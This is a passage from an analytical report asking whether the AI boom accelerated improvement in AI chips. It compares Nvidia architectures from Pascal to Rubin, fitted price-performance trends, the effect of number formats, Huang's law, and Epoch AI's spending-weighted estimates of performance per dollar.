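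New architectures, however, did not arrive any more often. The dates up to Hopper (the H100's architecture) come from The Next Platform:

| Architecture | Announced or launched | Months since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal | April 2016 | — |
| Volta | May 2017 | 13 |
| Ampere | May 2020 | 36 |
| Hopper | March 2022 | 22 |
| Blackwell | March 2024 | 24 |
| Rubin | January 2026 | 22 |

The average gap between generations was just under 24 months from Pascal to Hopper and 23 months from Hopper to Rubin. Shipment dates give slightly more support to the idea that the boom sped up releases. The H100 shipped 29 months after the A100, and the next two generations took about 24 months each. But the 29-month baseline is a single gap, which makes it weak, and Feynman's 2028 date would keep the interval at roughly two years or more.

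Nvidia keeps to a yearly schedule by releasing upgrades in the years between new architectures. The H200 kept the H100's processor and added more and faster memory, and Blackwell Ultra and Rubin Ultra also reuse existing architectures. Nvidia had done this before. The Next Platform called the yearly schedule a "return to form", and its list shows that Nvidia followed its May 2012 Kepler chips with another Kepler product a year later.

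More frequent releases do not necessarily raise the yearly rate of improvement. If each new architecture is 2.25 times as good as the one two years earlier, chips improve by 50% a year. If Nvidia adds a chip midway that is 1.5 times as good as its predecessor, the rate is still 50% a year. It would rise only if chips improved by more than 2.25 times over the two years. Buyers in the second year do get a better chip than they otherwise would have. Averaged over the two-year cycle, the newest chip on sale is half a year more advanced than it would have been, a one-time gain of about 22%.

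Transistor counts give a first indication of the size of those steps. Nvidia lists 54 billion transistors for the A100, 80 billion for the H100 and 208 billion for Blackwell, and Mujtaba gives 336 billion for Rubin. Much of Blackwell's increase came from joining two large pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package. Per die, the count rose 48% with the H100, 30% with Blackwell and 62% with Rubin. The H100 and Rubin each moved to a new node, while Blackwell did not. Rubin's per-die increase was the largest of the three, but process research from before the boom explains much of it. Transistor counts are only loosely related to performance per dollar or per watt, so they cannot show whether the boom sped up improvement in either.

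On this evidence, Nvidia kept releasing new architectures about every two years and added smaller upgrades in between, so the release schedule alone is not a sign that its chips began improving faster.

### The Rubin Ultra redesign

Rubin Ultra was supposed to be a much larger upgrade than the H200 or Blackwell Ultra. In March 2026 Nvidia showed a version with four dies, twice as many as Rubin, and a terabyte of memory (Shilov, *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray, the world's first AI GPU*). A new rack called Kyber would hold 144 of these packages, compared with 72 in the existing rack.

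Within weeks, there were signs that manufacturers could not make the four-die Rubin Ultra economically. TrendForce, citing the Taiwanese newspaper *Commercial Times*, reported on April 1 that foundry plans were still based on two dies. A four-die package would have covered 7.5 to 8 times the reticle limit, the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. At that size, the base of the package reportedly bent in several directions, and the dies did not make full contact with it. At the end of June, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (Shilov, 2026) relayed SemiAnalysis' report that Nvidia had dropped the design over "manufacturing execution concerns". Some critics said this was already known.

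If each die has a 95% chance of attaching properly and one bad connection ruins everything in the package, about 90% of two-die packages will work, compared with 81% of four-die packages. The four-die design then costs about 11% more per working die, before counting the memory lost in failed packages. So a four-die chip can be twice as fast as a two-die chip and still offer less computation per dollar.

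For the same reason, the cancellation may matter less to buyers than the halved size suggests. Wccftech expected Nvidia to keep the promised performance by mounting two of the smaller packages on a board. The amount of silicon would be the same, but Nvidia loses the tighter connection among four dies, and signals between packages generally use more energy than signals within one.

The rack also had problems. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) attributed the reported delay to a 78-layer circuit board, almost a square meter in area, that replaces about 20,000 cables. Nvidia responded that its roadmap was "intact" but did not say whether it meant the original one. In November it still listed Rubin Ultra for 2027, according to Kerravala.

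Nvidia had more money for research than ever, but TSMC's panel-based packaging, which might avoid the bending, will not be in volume production until late 2028 at the earliest. The boom may even have made Rubin Ultra worse. By August, memory was so scarce that Nvidia was testing versions with memory reduced to 192 or 256 gigabytes and with HBM4 instead of the newer HBM4E, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. Li (2026), in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*, saw this as a sign that the shortage was starting to change even Nvidia's most advanced products.

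### When an effect should first appear

The boom's earliest effects would be late changes to existing designs, such as the balance of number formats in Blackwell Ultra, and these could have reached customers in 2025. An architecture begun just after ChatGPT's release would have shipped between late 2025 and late 2026, so Rubin is the first Nvidia chip that the boom could have affected substantially.

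But industry research spending rose later than demand, and did not clearly exceed its earlier forecast until 2024. With a delay of three to four years, that increase would first show up in new architectures in 2027 or 2028, when Rubin Ultra and Feynman are due. The much larger increases of 2026 would show up around 2029 or 2030. New process nodes take at least five years, so research begun in 2023 or 2024 would affect them in 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, and possibly not until well into the 2030s.

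Some effects could come sooner, because companies can add engineers to projects already under way. But research paid for by the boom is unlikely to have caused any unusually fast improvement in chips that shipped before 2025.

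## Launch specifications and prices

Researchers have made several estimates of how fast chips improve by fitting a growth rate to the specifications and launch prices of many chips. These estimates provide a baseline from before the boom, but they are less useful for finding a change in 2022, which requires comparing individual chips.

### The baseline before the boom

In 2022 Epoch AI studied 470 GPUs that Nvidia, AMD and Intel released between 2006 and 2021. These chips all came out before ChatGPT, so the boom cannot have affected them. Epoch AI measured price-performance for several groups:

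| Group | Chips | Doubling time | 95% range | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs, 32-bit | 470 | 2.46 years | 2.24 to 2.72 | 33% |
| GPUs with a 16-bit speed, 16-bit | 91 | 2.30 years | 1.69 to 3.62 | 35% |
| GPUs used in machine learning, 32-bit | 26 | 2.07 years | 1.54 to 3.13 | 40% |
| Best value in each month, 32-bit | 57 | 2.95 years | 2.54 to 3.52 | 26% |

The GPUs used in machine learning appear to have improved fastest, but the 2.46-year doubling time for all GPUs is well within their range. Epoch AI also suspected that AI researchers had bought better GPUs over time. A group that starts with mid-range chips and ends with the best ones will improve faster than the technology does. Epoch AI therefore preferred a doubling time of about 2.5 years.

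Epoch AI's 2023 follow-up covered 47 accelerators used in notable AI work. It found that price-performance doubled every 2.1 years and that performance per watt doubled every 3.0 years (90% range 2.7 to 3.3 years), a gain of 26% a year.

Both headline figures are for 32-bit arithmetic on a GPU's ordinary circuits. They leave out tensor cores, circuits that multiply blocks of numbers at once, which Nvidia introduced with its V100 chip in 2017. Epoch AI estimated that 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores is about 8 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip, and 8-bit arithmetic about 13 times. Our World in Data's chart *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) also uses 32-bit speeds, so it understates the performance per dollar that AI users get.

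Including tensor cores raises the baseline growth rate for performance per watt. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) used 16-bit tensor speeds, whereas the 2023 study used 32-bit speeds. The baseline for judging whether growth accelerated after 2022 could therefore be 26% or 40% a year, and growth of 35% would be an acceleration only against the 26% baseline.

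### Nvidia's data-center chips from 2007 to 2025

Del Sozzo and colleagues studied only Nvidia's data-center GPUs, since these do most AI work. Across all 102 chips, 16-bit speed grew 62.3% a year and launch prices grew 14.8%. They estimate that 16-bit speed per dollar grew 40.8% a year, which is consistent with those two rates (1.623 / 1.148 ≈ 1.41).

They also picked out the top chip of each year, 18 in all. In this group, speed grew 68.7% a year and power 8.6%, so performance per watt grew 55.4% a year. Launch prices rose 22.7% a year, and performance per dollar improved slightly more slowly than across the whole range of chips.

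These rates are faster than Epoch AI's partly because of how Del Sozzo and colleagues built the series. Nvidia's GPUs had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so the "16-bit" series uses 32-bit speeds until then, 16-bit speeds on ordinary circuits in 2016, and tensor-core speeds from 2017. Del Sozzo and colleagues justify this by noting that older chips had to run 16-bit work on their 32-bit circuits. The series therefore fairly describes what users could do at the time, but it includes a jump in the middle that they put at roughly tenfold, and a fitted line spreads that jump over all 18 years. In a series with one chip a year, removing a tenfold step in 2017 would lower the 55% annual growth in performance per watt to about 30%.

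In *To Store or To Regenerate?*, a study of storage costs, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted similar trends to Epoch AI's hardware data. They found that the price of a given 16-bit speed fell 30% a year, equivalent to a 43% rise in performance per dollar. Between their two example chips, performance per dollar rose more slowly, by 27% a year. The V100 cost $92 per trillion FLOP/s in 2017, and the B200, the main Blackwell chip, cost about $18 in 2024. The fitted rate is higher because the fit includes chips from before tensor cores.

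Launch prices are the weakest part of all these studies. Nvidia does not usually announce launch prices for its top chips, and Del Sozzo and colleagues had to drop about a third of the chips they studied from the price analysis.

### Why one fitted line cannot show a break

Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted the exponential curve introduced earlier by taking logarithms, which turns it into a straight line:

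ln *Y* = ln *α* + *βt*

The regression sets *α* and *β* to minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the chips. Using a single *β* assumes that growth was the same in 2010 and 2024. A close fit does not confirm that assumption, since a line can fit 18 years of data well even if growth changed in the last three.

Suppose one chip was released each year, and performance per dollar grew 40% a year from 2007 to 2022 and then 60% a year until 2025. A single trend line fitted to the whole period would give a growth rate of 41.7% a year, less than two percentage points above the earlier rate, even though growth rose by twenty points after 2022.

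To test for a break, one can add a term that is zero until 2022 and then grows by one each year:

ln *Y* = *a* + *βt* + *γ* max(0, *t* − 2022)

Growth is then *e*^*β* − 1 before 2022 and *e*^(*β*+*γ*) − 1 afterwards, and acceleration means *γ* is above zero. But only chips released after 2022 provide information about *γ*. The top chips include only three of these, and the one for 2023 is a version of the H100.

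Such a test could detect only a large change, because the data are widely scattered. The top chips typically lie around 50% above or below the fitted line for performance per dollar. By a rough estimate, growth would have had to rise from 38% a year to about 90% for the test to detect the change at the 90% confidence level. The test would probably miss a rise from 38% to 60%, even though that would be very valuable to buyers.

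### From the P100 to Rubin

Comparing each Nvidia flagship with the one before avoids averaging over the whole period, but it relies on only a few chips. The table starts with the P100 of 2016, the first flagship with 16-bit circuits. Speeds are peak speeds without sparsity.

| Chip | Announced or launched | Launch price | Power | 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Per watt (trillion FLOP/s) | Per dollar (billion FLOP/s) |
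|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | April 2016 | $5,700 | 300 W | 21.2 | 0.07 | 3.7 |
| V100 | May 2017 | $11,500 | 300 W | 125 | 0.42 | 10.9 |
| A100 | May 2020 | — | 400 W | 312 | 0.78 | — |
| H100 | March 2022 | $34,000 | 700 W | 990 | 1.41 | 29.1 |
| B200 | March 2024 | $40,000 | 1,000 W | 2,250 | 2.25 | 56.3 |
| Rubin | January 2026 | — | 2,300 W | 4,000 | 1.74 | — |

The P100 and H100 prices come from Epoch AI, and the V100 and B200 prices come from Zheng and colleagues. The P100 and V100 speeds come from *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally. Rubin's speed comes from Nvidia's product page. Most of the power ratings come from *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026), a chart by the Japanese bank MUFG. The chart lists 1,200 watts for the B200, but the table uses the roughly 1,000 watts implied by Zheng and colleagues' energy figure.

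The yearly rates, before inflation, are:

| Step | Months | Per watt, 16-bit | Per dollar, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 to V100 | 13 | +414% | +169% |
| V100 to A100 | 36 | +23% | } +23% from V100 to H100 |
| A100 to H100 | 22 | +38% | } |
| H100 to B200 | 24 | +26% | +39% |
| B200 to Rubin | 22 | −13% | Depends on Rubin's price |

The step from the P100 to the V100 is very large because the V100 introduced tensor cores. Whether performance per dollar accelerated depends largely on whether that step is included. From the P100 to the H100, performance per dollar grew 42% a year, so the 39% a year from the H100 to the B200 looks like a slight slowdown. If the comparison starts with the V100 instead, growth accelerated sharply, from 23% a year before the H100 to 39% after it. The second comparison is better for judging the underlying rate, because companies can introduce tensor cores only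 once.

Even so, the evidence for acceleration is thin, because it rests on three prices from two sources. Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures appear to imply a price of $45,000 for the B200, which would reduce the 39% to 31%. Inflation matters less, since US consumer prices rose about 3.6% a year in both periods. The B200's architecture dates from before the boom, so research funded by the boom cannot explain most of the gain. Part of the gain comes from Nvidia's pricing. The B200 has twice as much silicon as the H100 but cost only 18% more, which was possible because production costs were well below the launch price.

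Growth in 16-bit performance per watt did not speed up. Performance per watt rose 29% a year from the V100 to the H100 and 26% a year from the H100 to the B200, then fell with Rubin.

Depending on its power rating, Rubin's 16-bit performance per watt ranges from clearly lower than the B200's to about the same. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* reported that Nvidia had raised the rating from 1,800 to 2,300 watts to increase clock speed and memory bandwidth. Nvidia's page suggests that the chips will run below the higher rating in practice. It lists 40,000 Rubin chips for a 100-megawatt site, or 2,500 watts per chip including the general-purpose processors, networking and cooling. If Rubin can reach its listed speed at 1,800 watts, it delivers 2.22 trillion FLOP/s per watt at 16 bits, almost exactly the same as the B200.

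Rubin's launch price is not public. If it cost about $71,000, its 16-bit performance per dollar would equal the B200's. For performance per dollar to keep improving at 39% a year, Rubin would have to cost about $39,000, less than the B200. If its price followed the trend for top chips, a rise of 22.7% a year, it would cost about $58,000 and performance per dollar would grow 12% a year.

### The effect of fewer bits

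AI developers increasingly use 8-bit and 4-bit formats, so a 16-bit comparison leaves out some of the improvement they get from newer chips. The next table repeats the calculation for performance per watt at 8 bits and at each chip's fastest format. The fastest format is 16-bit for the V100, 8-bit for the A100 and H100, and 4-bit for the B200 and Rubin.

| Step | 16-bit | 8-bit | Fastest format |
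|---|---|---|---|
| V100 to A100 | +23% | — | +55% |
| A100 to H100 | +38% | +38% | +38% |
| H100 to B200 | +26% | +26% | +78% |
| B200 to Rubin | −13% | +33% | +33% |

(The A100 could also multiply 4-bit integers, at 1,248 trillion operations per second according to slides published by the ACM, a computing society. Counting these would make the A100 look better and the H100's gain much smaller.)

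The B200's 78% a year looks like a boom mostly because it compares 4-bit operations on the B200 with 8-bit operations on the H100. At a fixed format, the figure is 26%. The new format doubled the count of operations over two years, equivalent to 41% a year. Performance per dollar shows the same effect, rising 39% a year from the H100 to the B200 at a fixed format and 97% a year at each chip's fastest format.

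This also explains why Epoch AI's figure, cited earlier, put the H100's computation per dollar at seventeen times that of the P100, Nvidia's 2016 flagship. The table above gives only 7.8 times at 16 bits, but comparing the H100's 8-bit speed with the P100's 16-bit speed gives about 16 times.

Rubin, by contrast, has no new format. The B200 is four times as fast at 4 bits as at 16, as expected from halving the bits twice, while Rubin is 8.75 times as fast. Nvidia sped up both the 8-bit and the 4-bit circuits far more than the 16-bit ones, so how much a customer gains from Rubin depends heavily on the format. At the $58,000 price assumed above, performance per dollar would grow 12% a year at 16 bits and 71% a year at 8 bits.

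The 8-bit column is probably the fairest guide to progress since 2020, because AI developers use 8-bit arithmetic widely and the A100 already supported it. Performance per watt grew 38% a year from the A100 to the H100 and 29% a year from the H100 to Rubin. If Rubin is rated at 1,800 watts, the second figure also becomes 38%. Neither figure shows acceleration over the four years as a whole, although at 1,800 watts the last step alone would be 52% a year. A step of that size is interesting, particularly because Rubin is the first Nvidia chip that the boom could have influenced substantially, but one step is not enough to establish a new trend.

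### Where the gains came from

A chip can be faster because it has more silicon, more transistors in the same amount of silicon, or circuits that do more with each transistor. The table below splits each step's increase in peak speed, at the fastest format, into factors that multiply to give the total. It uses the earlier transistor counts and treats all dies as about the same size, since Nvidia's largest are all close to the lithography limit of 858 square millimeters.

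| Source of higher speed | A100 to H100 | H100 to B200 | B200 to Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer bits in the fastest format | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| More dies | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| More transistors per die | 1.48 | 1.30 | 1.62 |
| Low-bit circuits favored over 16-bit | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.19 |
| Clock speed and other design changes | 2.14 | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| **Total increase in speed** | **3.2** | **4.5** | **3.9** |
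| Increase in power | 1.75 | 1.43 | 2.30 |

Power has its own row because it works through the other factors. With more power, a chip can run at a higher clock speed or keep more of its transistors switching at once.

The gain Nvidia can most plausibly repeat is fitting more transistors on each die by moving to a newer process node. This gain will continue as long as TSMC keeps developing new nodes, but it is modest by the standards of this market. Transistors also improve less in energy use than in number. Dally attributes only a 2.5-fold gain in performance over ten years, or about 10% a year, to the manufacturing process.

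Nvidia can increase a chip's silicon area by adding more dies. A second die makes the packaged chip faster but roughly doubles its silicon cost and power, so speed per dollar and per watt don't necessarily improve. Doubling again to four dies is also hard to manufacture, as the Rubin Ultra showed.

*Power.* The power of Nvidia's flagship chips rose from 300 watts for the P100 to 700 watts for the H100, or 15% a year. It then rose 36% a year from the H100 to Rubin, the clearest acceleration in any of the specifications. Higher power makes each chip faster but doesn't by itself increase computation per watt. MUFG notes that Blackwell and Rubin already need liquid cooling piped directly to the chip.

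Number formats have little room left to shrink, since going from 4 bits to 1 takes only two more halvings. Shifting silicon from 16-bit to low-bit circuits has a limit too, because little silicon is left to shift once the 16-bit circuits are small.

Dally's own breakdown covers a longer period. He traced a thousandfold increase in the speed of running AI models from the K20X of 2012 to the H100:

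| Source | Gain | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 16 times | 40% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 times | 37% |
| Process node | 2.5 times | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 times | 10% |

"Complex instructions" mainly means tensor cores. A GPU uses energy to fetch and decode every instruction, whatever arithmetic it then performs. For a single 16-bit multiply-and-add, Dally puts this overhead at twenty times the energy of the arithmetic. A tensor-core instruction performs so many operations at once that the overhead drops to 16% or 22% of the arithmetic energy. Eliminating the remaining overhead would save less than a fifth of the total energy, so this source of progress is almost used up.

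Using fewer bits per number helps for a similar physical reason. In Dally's figures for an older process, multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), compared with 1.1 for two 16-bit floating-point numbers and 0.2 for two 8-bit integers. The circuits shrink in about the same proportion. But reading one 32-bit number from ordinary memory chips takes 640 picojoules, so reducing the energy used for arithmetic brings smaller and smaller gains unless the chip also moves less data.

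A small test chip built by Dally's team gives some reason for more optimism. Made on TSMC's 5-nanometer process, it performs 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per second per watt, over ten times the B200's figure. It uses better methods to choose the range that each group of 4-bit numbers covers, which reduces the error from having so few bits. The comparison favors the test chip, which covers 0.153 square millimeters, runs at very low voltage and does not have to supply a large model with data. Still, the result suggests that designers can save energy without a new process node or fewer bits. More research could plausibly speed up that kind of work, but the specifications of chips on sale do not yet show a speedup.

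### Huang's law

The claim that GPUs improve much faster than other chips is called "Huang's law", after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. It has no fixed definition. The original version was a 25-fold improvement every five years, or 90% a year. According to The Chip Letter's *There’s a new law going on*, the journalist Christopher Mims adopted the name in 2020 and described AI chips as more than doubling in performance every two years, or more than about 41% a year. At a trade show in 2024, Nvidia presented a thousandfold gain over eight years, close to 138% a year.

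The 2024 version compares 19 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s on the P100 with 20,000 trillion 4-bit FLOP/s on Blackwell, with sparsity. Sparsity accounts for a factor of two and the shorter format for a factor of four. Without them the gain is about 130-fold, or 84% a year. Excluding the one-time jump from tensor cores as well reduces the gain to roughly 47% a year, and some of that comes from using two dies and more power.

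Del Sozzo and colleagues mainly criticize the law for using the peak speeds of only five chips or architectures and for mixing number formats. They find mixing formats especially misleading for forecasts, because the number of bits cannot keep falling. Their own fastest estimate, for 16-bit arithmetic with sparsity, is 73% a year. In its 2022 study, Epoch AI judged even the older 90% version of the law "strongly overstated" for GPUs in general.

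Nvidia can reasonably reply that developers who moved from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic did get more useful computation from each chip, and that it had to design the circuits that made the move worthwhile. *Heeding Huang's Law*, a post by Merritt on Nvidia's blog, describes each new chip as the product of new inventions, whereas engineers once relied mainly on smaller transistors. This supports the law as a record of what Nvidia achieved, but not as a steady rate to project forward. The law also leaves out price and power, so it could hold even if computation per dollar did not improve.

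Wccftech more recently reported a larger gain, of 40 million times in ten years, with Vera Rubin. Rubin's 4-bit speed is about 1,650 times the P100's 16-bit speed, so most of the reported gain must come from something other than faster chips, such as connecting many more of them.

### Gaming cards, CPUs and 64-bit arithmetic

Gaming GPUs are a natural comparison group for accelerators, since Nvidia designs them with much of the same technology. These are its top gaming cards at their list prices, using ordinary 32-bit speeds:

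| Card | Launch | Price | Power | Speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Per dollar (billion FLOP/s) | Per watt (trillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | September 2020 | $1,499 | 350 W | 35.6 | 23.7 | 0.10 |
| RTX 4090 | October 2022 | $1,599 | 450 W | 82.6 | 51.7 | 0.18 |
| RTX 5090 | January 2025 | $1,999 | 575 W | 104.8 | 52.4 | 0.18 |

Performance per dollar grew 45% a year from the first card to the second and then less than 1% a year. Over roughly the same period, the annual growth rate for data-center chips rose from 23% to 39%. Subtracting the change for the cards from the change for data-center chips, as in the phone-processor example earlier, would mean attributing a gain of about 60 percentage points a year to the boom.

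Comparing accelerators with Nvidia's gaming cards cannot show how fast accelerators would have improved without the boom. The RTX 4090 improved so much largely because Nvidia moved its gaming cards from an older Samsung process to TSMC's 5-nanometer class, and the RTX 5090 stayed there. The B200 accelerator also stayed on that class but gained a second die, which the RTX 5090 did not. The boom may also have harmed the gaming cards by giving Nvidia better uses for its engineers and for the memory it could buy. The comparison does show that Nvidia's chips did not all improve faster after 2022.

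A wider set of GPUs gives a steadier long-run rate. Baily and co-authors, cited by Del Sozzo and colleagues, included mobile, desktop and workstation GPUs and found that the price of a given speed fell about 24% a year. They used ordinary 32-bit speeds and did not estimate a separate rate for the years after 2022. Their figure equals a 32% annual rise in performance per dollar, close to Epoch AI's 33% for all GPUs before the boom.

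CPUs, which are general-purpose processors, are further removed from AI demand. AI Impacts, cited by Epoch AI, estimates that their performance per dollar has grown about tenfold every 7.7 years since 1940, or 35% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues say that CPU progress is now slowing. If it slowed further after 2022 while accelerators held their pace, the boom might have prevented a similar slowdown in accelerators. But a CPU slowdown that began years earlier is weak evidence for that, because accelerators were already pulling ahead through tensor cores and shorter number formats.

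The last comparison is between two kinds of arithmetic on the same Nvidia chips. Scientific work such as climate and physics simulations needs the high precision of 64-bit numbers, which AI hardly uses. The 64-bit speed of Nvidia's top chips grew 41.2% a year over the long run and peaked with the H100 at 67 trillion FLOP/s. Blackwell Ultra reaches less than 2 trillion. Nvidia lists 33 trillion for Rubin, about half the H100's speed at more than three times the rated power, so 64-bit performance per watt fell by 85% from the H100 to Rubin.

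Nvidia shifted silicon from 64-bit arithmetic to AI formats because the two compete for space on the same die. This is good evidence that AI demand changed what Nvidia designed, including Blackwell Ultra, which came late enough for the boom to influence its final balance of formats. It also makes 64-bit speed a poor control. If Nvidia moves a fixed amount of silicon from 64-bit to 4-bit circuits, 64-bit speed falls and 4-bit speed rises even if engineering has not improved, so the gap between them overstates progress.

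Rubin can also imitate 64-bit arithmetic by combining many low-bit operations. Glenn K. Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on supercomputing hardware, lists 200 trillion FLOP/s for multiplying 64-bit matrices this way. Per watt, that is only about 9% below the H100's 64-bit speed. Scientists whose programs can't use this method are better off with an H100.

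## What buyers got for their money

The performance buyers got per dollar depended on how many of each chip they ordered and how much they paid, as well as on the chips' launch specifications. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that, across 24 accelerators sold between 2023 and 2025, the performance an average dollar bought grew 49% a year after inflation, fast enough to double every 1.7 years.

### How the average works

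For each quarter, the calculation divides the combined performance of all the chips sold by the total spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ (*TPP* × *units*) / Σ (*price* × *units*)

Here *TPP* is a chip's Total Processing Performance, and Σ sums over every type of chip. The result is an average weighted by spending, so a chip that makes up 70% of spending has 70% of the weight.

In the first quarter of 2023, for example, buyers spent $0.76 billion on A100s, $1.83 billion on H100s and $1.19 billion on other accelerators, in late-2025 dollars. Performance per dollar for these three groups was 0.63, 0.80 and 1.28 times that of an H100 at its 2025 price. Weighting each figure by its share of the $3.78 billion total gives an average of 0.92.

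Companies rarely publish sales by chip model. To estimate Nvidia's, Epoch AI's *Methodology* splits the company's reported revenue from AI computing hardware among chips, mostly using remarks from earnings calls, and divides each chip's share by its estimated price. If that price is too high, total spending stays the same but the estimates of chips sold and their total performance are too low.

In Epoch AI's sales data, the H100 and H200 share a price that falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. Every other chip has a single price throughout, including about $12,000 for the A100, $37,000 for the GB200 and $43,000 for the GB300. (The GB200 and GB300 are Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra GPUs that Nvidia sells together with its Grace processor.) These prices cover the accelerator but not the rest of the server.

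### The result, quarter by quarter

Repeating the calculation for all twelve quarters gives the following averages:

| Quarter | Performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) | Change from previous quarter | H100 and H200 share of spending | Blackwell share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 0.92 | — | 48% | — |
| 2023 Q2 | 0.87 | −6% | 63% | — |
| 2023 Q3 | 0.87 | 0% | 70% | — |
| 2023 Q4 | 0.89 | +3% | 86% | — |
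| 2024 Q1 | 0.94 | +5% | 72% | — |
| 2024 Q2 | 0.98 | +3% | 70% | — |
| 2024 Q3 | 1.03 | +6% | 71% | — |
| 2024 Q4 | 1.29 | +25% | 51% | 20% |
| 2025 Q1 | 1.60 | +24% | 21% | 47% |
| 2025 Q2 | 1.96 | +22% | 14% | 60% |
| 2025 Q3 | 2.27 | +16% | 7% | 72% |
| 2025 Q4 | 2.32 | +2% | 1% | 79% |

Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grew 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. On average, chips bought in 2024 delivered 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 delivered 91% more than those bought in 2024.

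The average rose from 0.92 to 2.32 in eleven quarters, or 40% a year. The 49% comes from fitting a trend line to all twelve quarters. Its slope is a weighted average of the quarterly changes, with the most weight on those in the middle of the period. The 6% fall at the start and the 2% rise at the end are two of the eleven changes (18%) but have only 8% of the weight, so the steep rises of late 2024 and early 2025 have more than an equal share. Neither figure is wrong, and 40% is within the 90% interval for the fitted rate, which runs from 36% to 66%. That interval is probably too narrow, because neighboring quarters contain mostly the same chips, so they are not independent observations.

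Prices add further uncertainty. The methodology gives ranges of $27,000 to $35,000 for an H100 in 2023, $33,000 to $42,000 for a GB200 and $38,000 to $49,000 for a GB300. Growth between the first and last quarters is 40% a year, but it would be 33% with the lowest H100 price and the highest GB200 and GB300 prices, and 48% with the reverse.

The assumed Blackwell prices may be too high. Huang said Nvidia had shipped three million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025, while Epoch AI estimates 2.54 million. If price explains the whole gap, each Blackwell cost about 15% less than assumed and offered about 18% more performance per dollar. Epoch AI may instead have assigned too much of Nvidia's revenue to the older H100.

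### A change of chips

Growth in average performance per dollar jumped from 6% a year to a doubling two years after ChatGPT's release. The growth rate partly measures how quickly Nvidia can replace one product with the next, because most prices in the calculation are fixed and the average changes mainly when buyers switch chips. A GB300 provides 2.33 times as much performance per dollar as an H100. If all buyers switched from the H100 to the GB300 within a year, the average would grow 133% that year. If they took four years, it would grow 24% a year.

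The series also covers only about one product cycle. It starts as the H100 is replacing the A100 and ends with Blackwell at nearly 80% of spending, by which time growth had almost stopped. Comparing quarters at the same stage of the cycle is one way to allow for this. Blackwell's share of spending in each quarter of 2025 was close to the H100's share two years earlier. Over those two-year gaps, performance per dollar grew 32%, 51%, 62% and 61% a year, which averages close to the fitted 49%. We can't tell whether that is an acceleration without the same figures for the switch from the V100 to the A100, and the series starts in 2023.

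The nearest substitute is a comparison of two flagship chips. Epoch AI calculates that, after inflation, the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was at its 2016 launch. That is 49% a year over nine years, the same as the recent rate. But the long-run figure includes a one-time gain from tensor cores. Without that gain, growth would have been slower, so the recent rate could still be somewhat faster than the underlying one.

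Pricing explains more of the jump than engineering does. In early 2023 an H100 was 3.2 times as fast as an A100 but cost 2.5 times as much, so buyers got only 27% more performance per dollar. In late 2024 a Blackwell GB200 was only 2.5 times as fast as an H100 but cost 1.3 times as much, so buyers got 91% more performance per dollar. The H100's own performance per dollar rose from 0.80 to 1.00 over the three years because of assumed price cuts and inflation, with no change to the chip.

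### The GB300's 4-bit speed

The GB300 has about 1.5 times the GB200's Total Processing Performance because its Blackwell Ultra design is unusually fast at 4 bits, but the two chips have the same 8-bit speed in the sales data.

If the GB300 were scored at its 8-bit speed, it would get about 1.5 per dollar, less than the GB200's 1.76, because it costs more. The average for the last quarter of 2025 would drop from 2.32 to 1.89, and the fitted growth rate would drop from 49% to 40% a year. Performance per dollar would not have risen between the third and fourth quarters.

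Developers who can run a model in 4-bit arithmetic benefit from the GB300's extra speed, so the higher figure is fair for them. The GB300 also has about 100 gigabytes more memory than the GB200, but neither version of the calculation includes this.

### Custom and export-limited chips

Google's TPU v6e scored 5.9 per dollar at the end of 2025 and Amazon's Trainium2 scored 4.4, far more than any Nvidia chip. Much of this advantage comes from pricing the chips at what Google and Amazon paid suppliers, about $4,100 for a TPU v6e and $4,000 for a Trainium2, because neither company sold them. The TPU price includes a gross margin of around 60% for Broadcom, but nothing for Google's design work. If Google sold the TPU v6e for more than about $10,300, an outside buyer would get less performance per dollar than from a GB300.

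Including other costs also narrows the gap. Google pays roughly $12,000 for the newer TPU v7, known as Ironwood, which at that price offers 2.9 times as much performance per dollar as a GB200. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports Google's claim that the total cost of owning an Ironwood chip is about 44% lower than that of a GB200 server. Since the two have similar 8-bit speeds, this implies about 1.6 times as much performance per dollar.

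The TPU v6e and Trainium2 together accounted for 5% of spending and 11% of performance in the last quarter of 2025. Without them, the average would have been 2.18 instead of 2.32. The number of Trainium2 chips Amazon received also has little effect on the result. Epoch AI first estimated 2.5 million by the end of 2025, then cut the estimate to 1.4 million after a disclosure by Amazon. Using the older estimate would raise the average only to about 2.36.

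The H20, Nvidia's slower chip for China, has the opposite effect. It performs about 15% as many 8-bit operations as an H100 and cost around $12,000, so it scored only 0.3 per dollar. From the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, it took about a tenth of all spending. The US government then banned its export in April 2025, and it had disappeared from the sales estimates by the end of the year. The H20 therefore held the average down during the slow period, and its disappearance made the later rise steeper:

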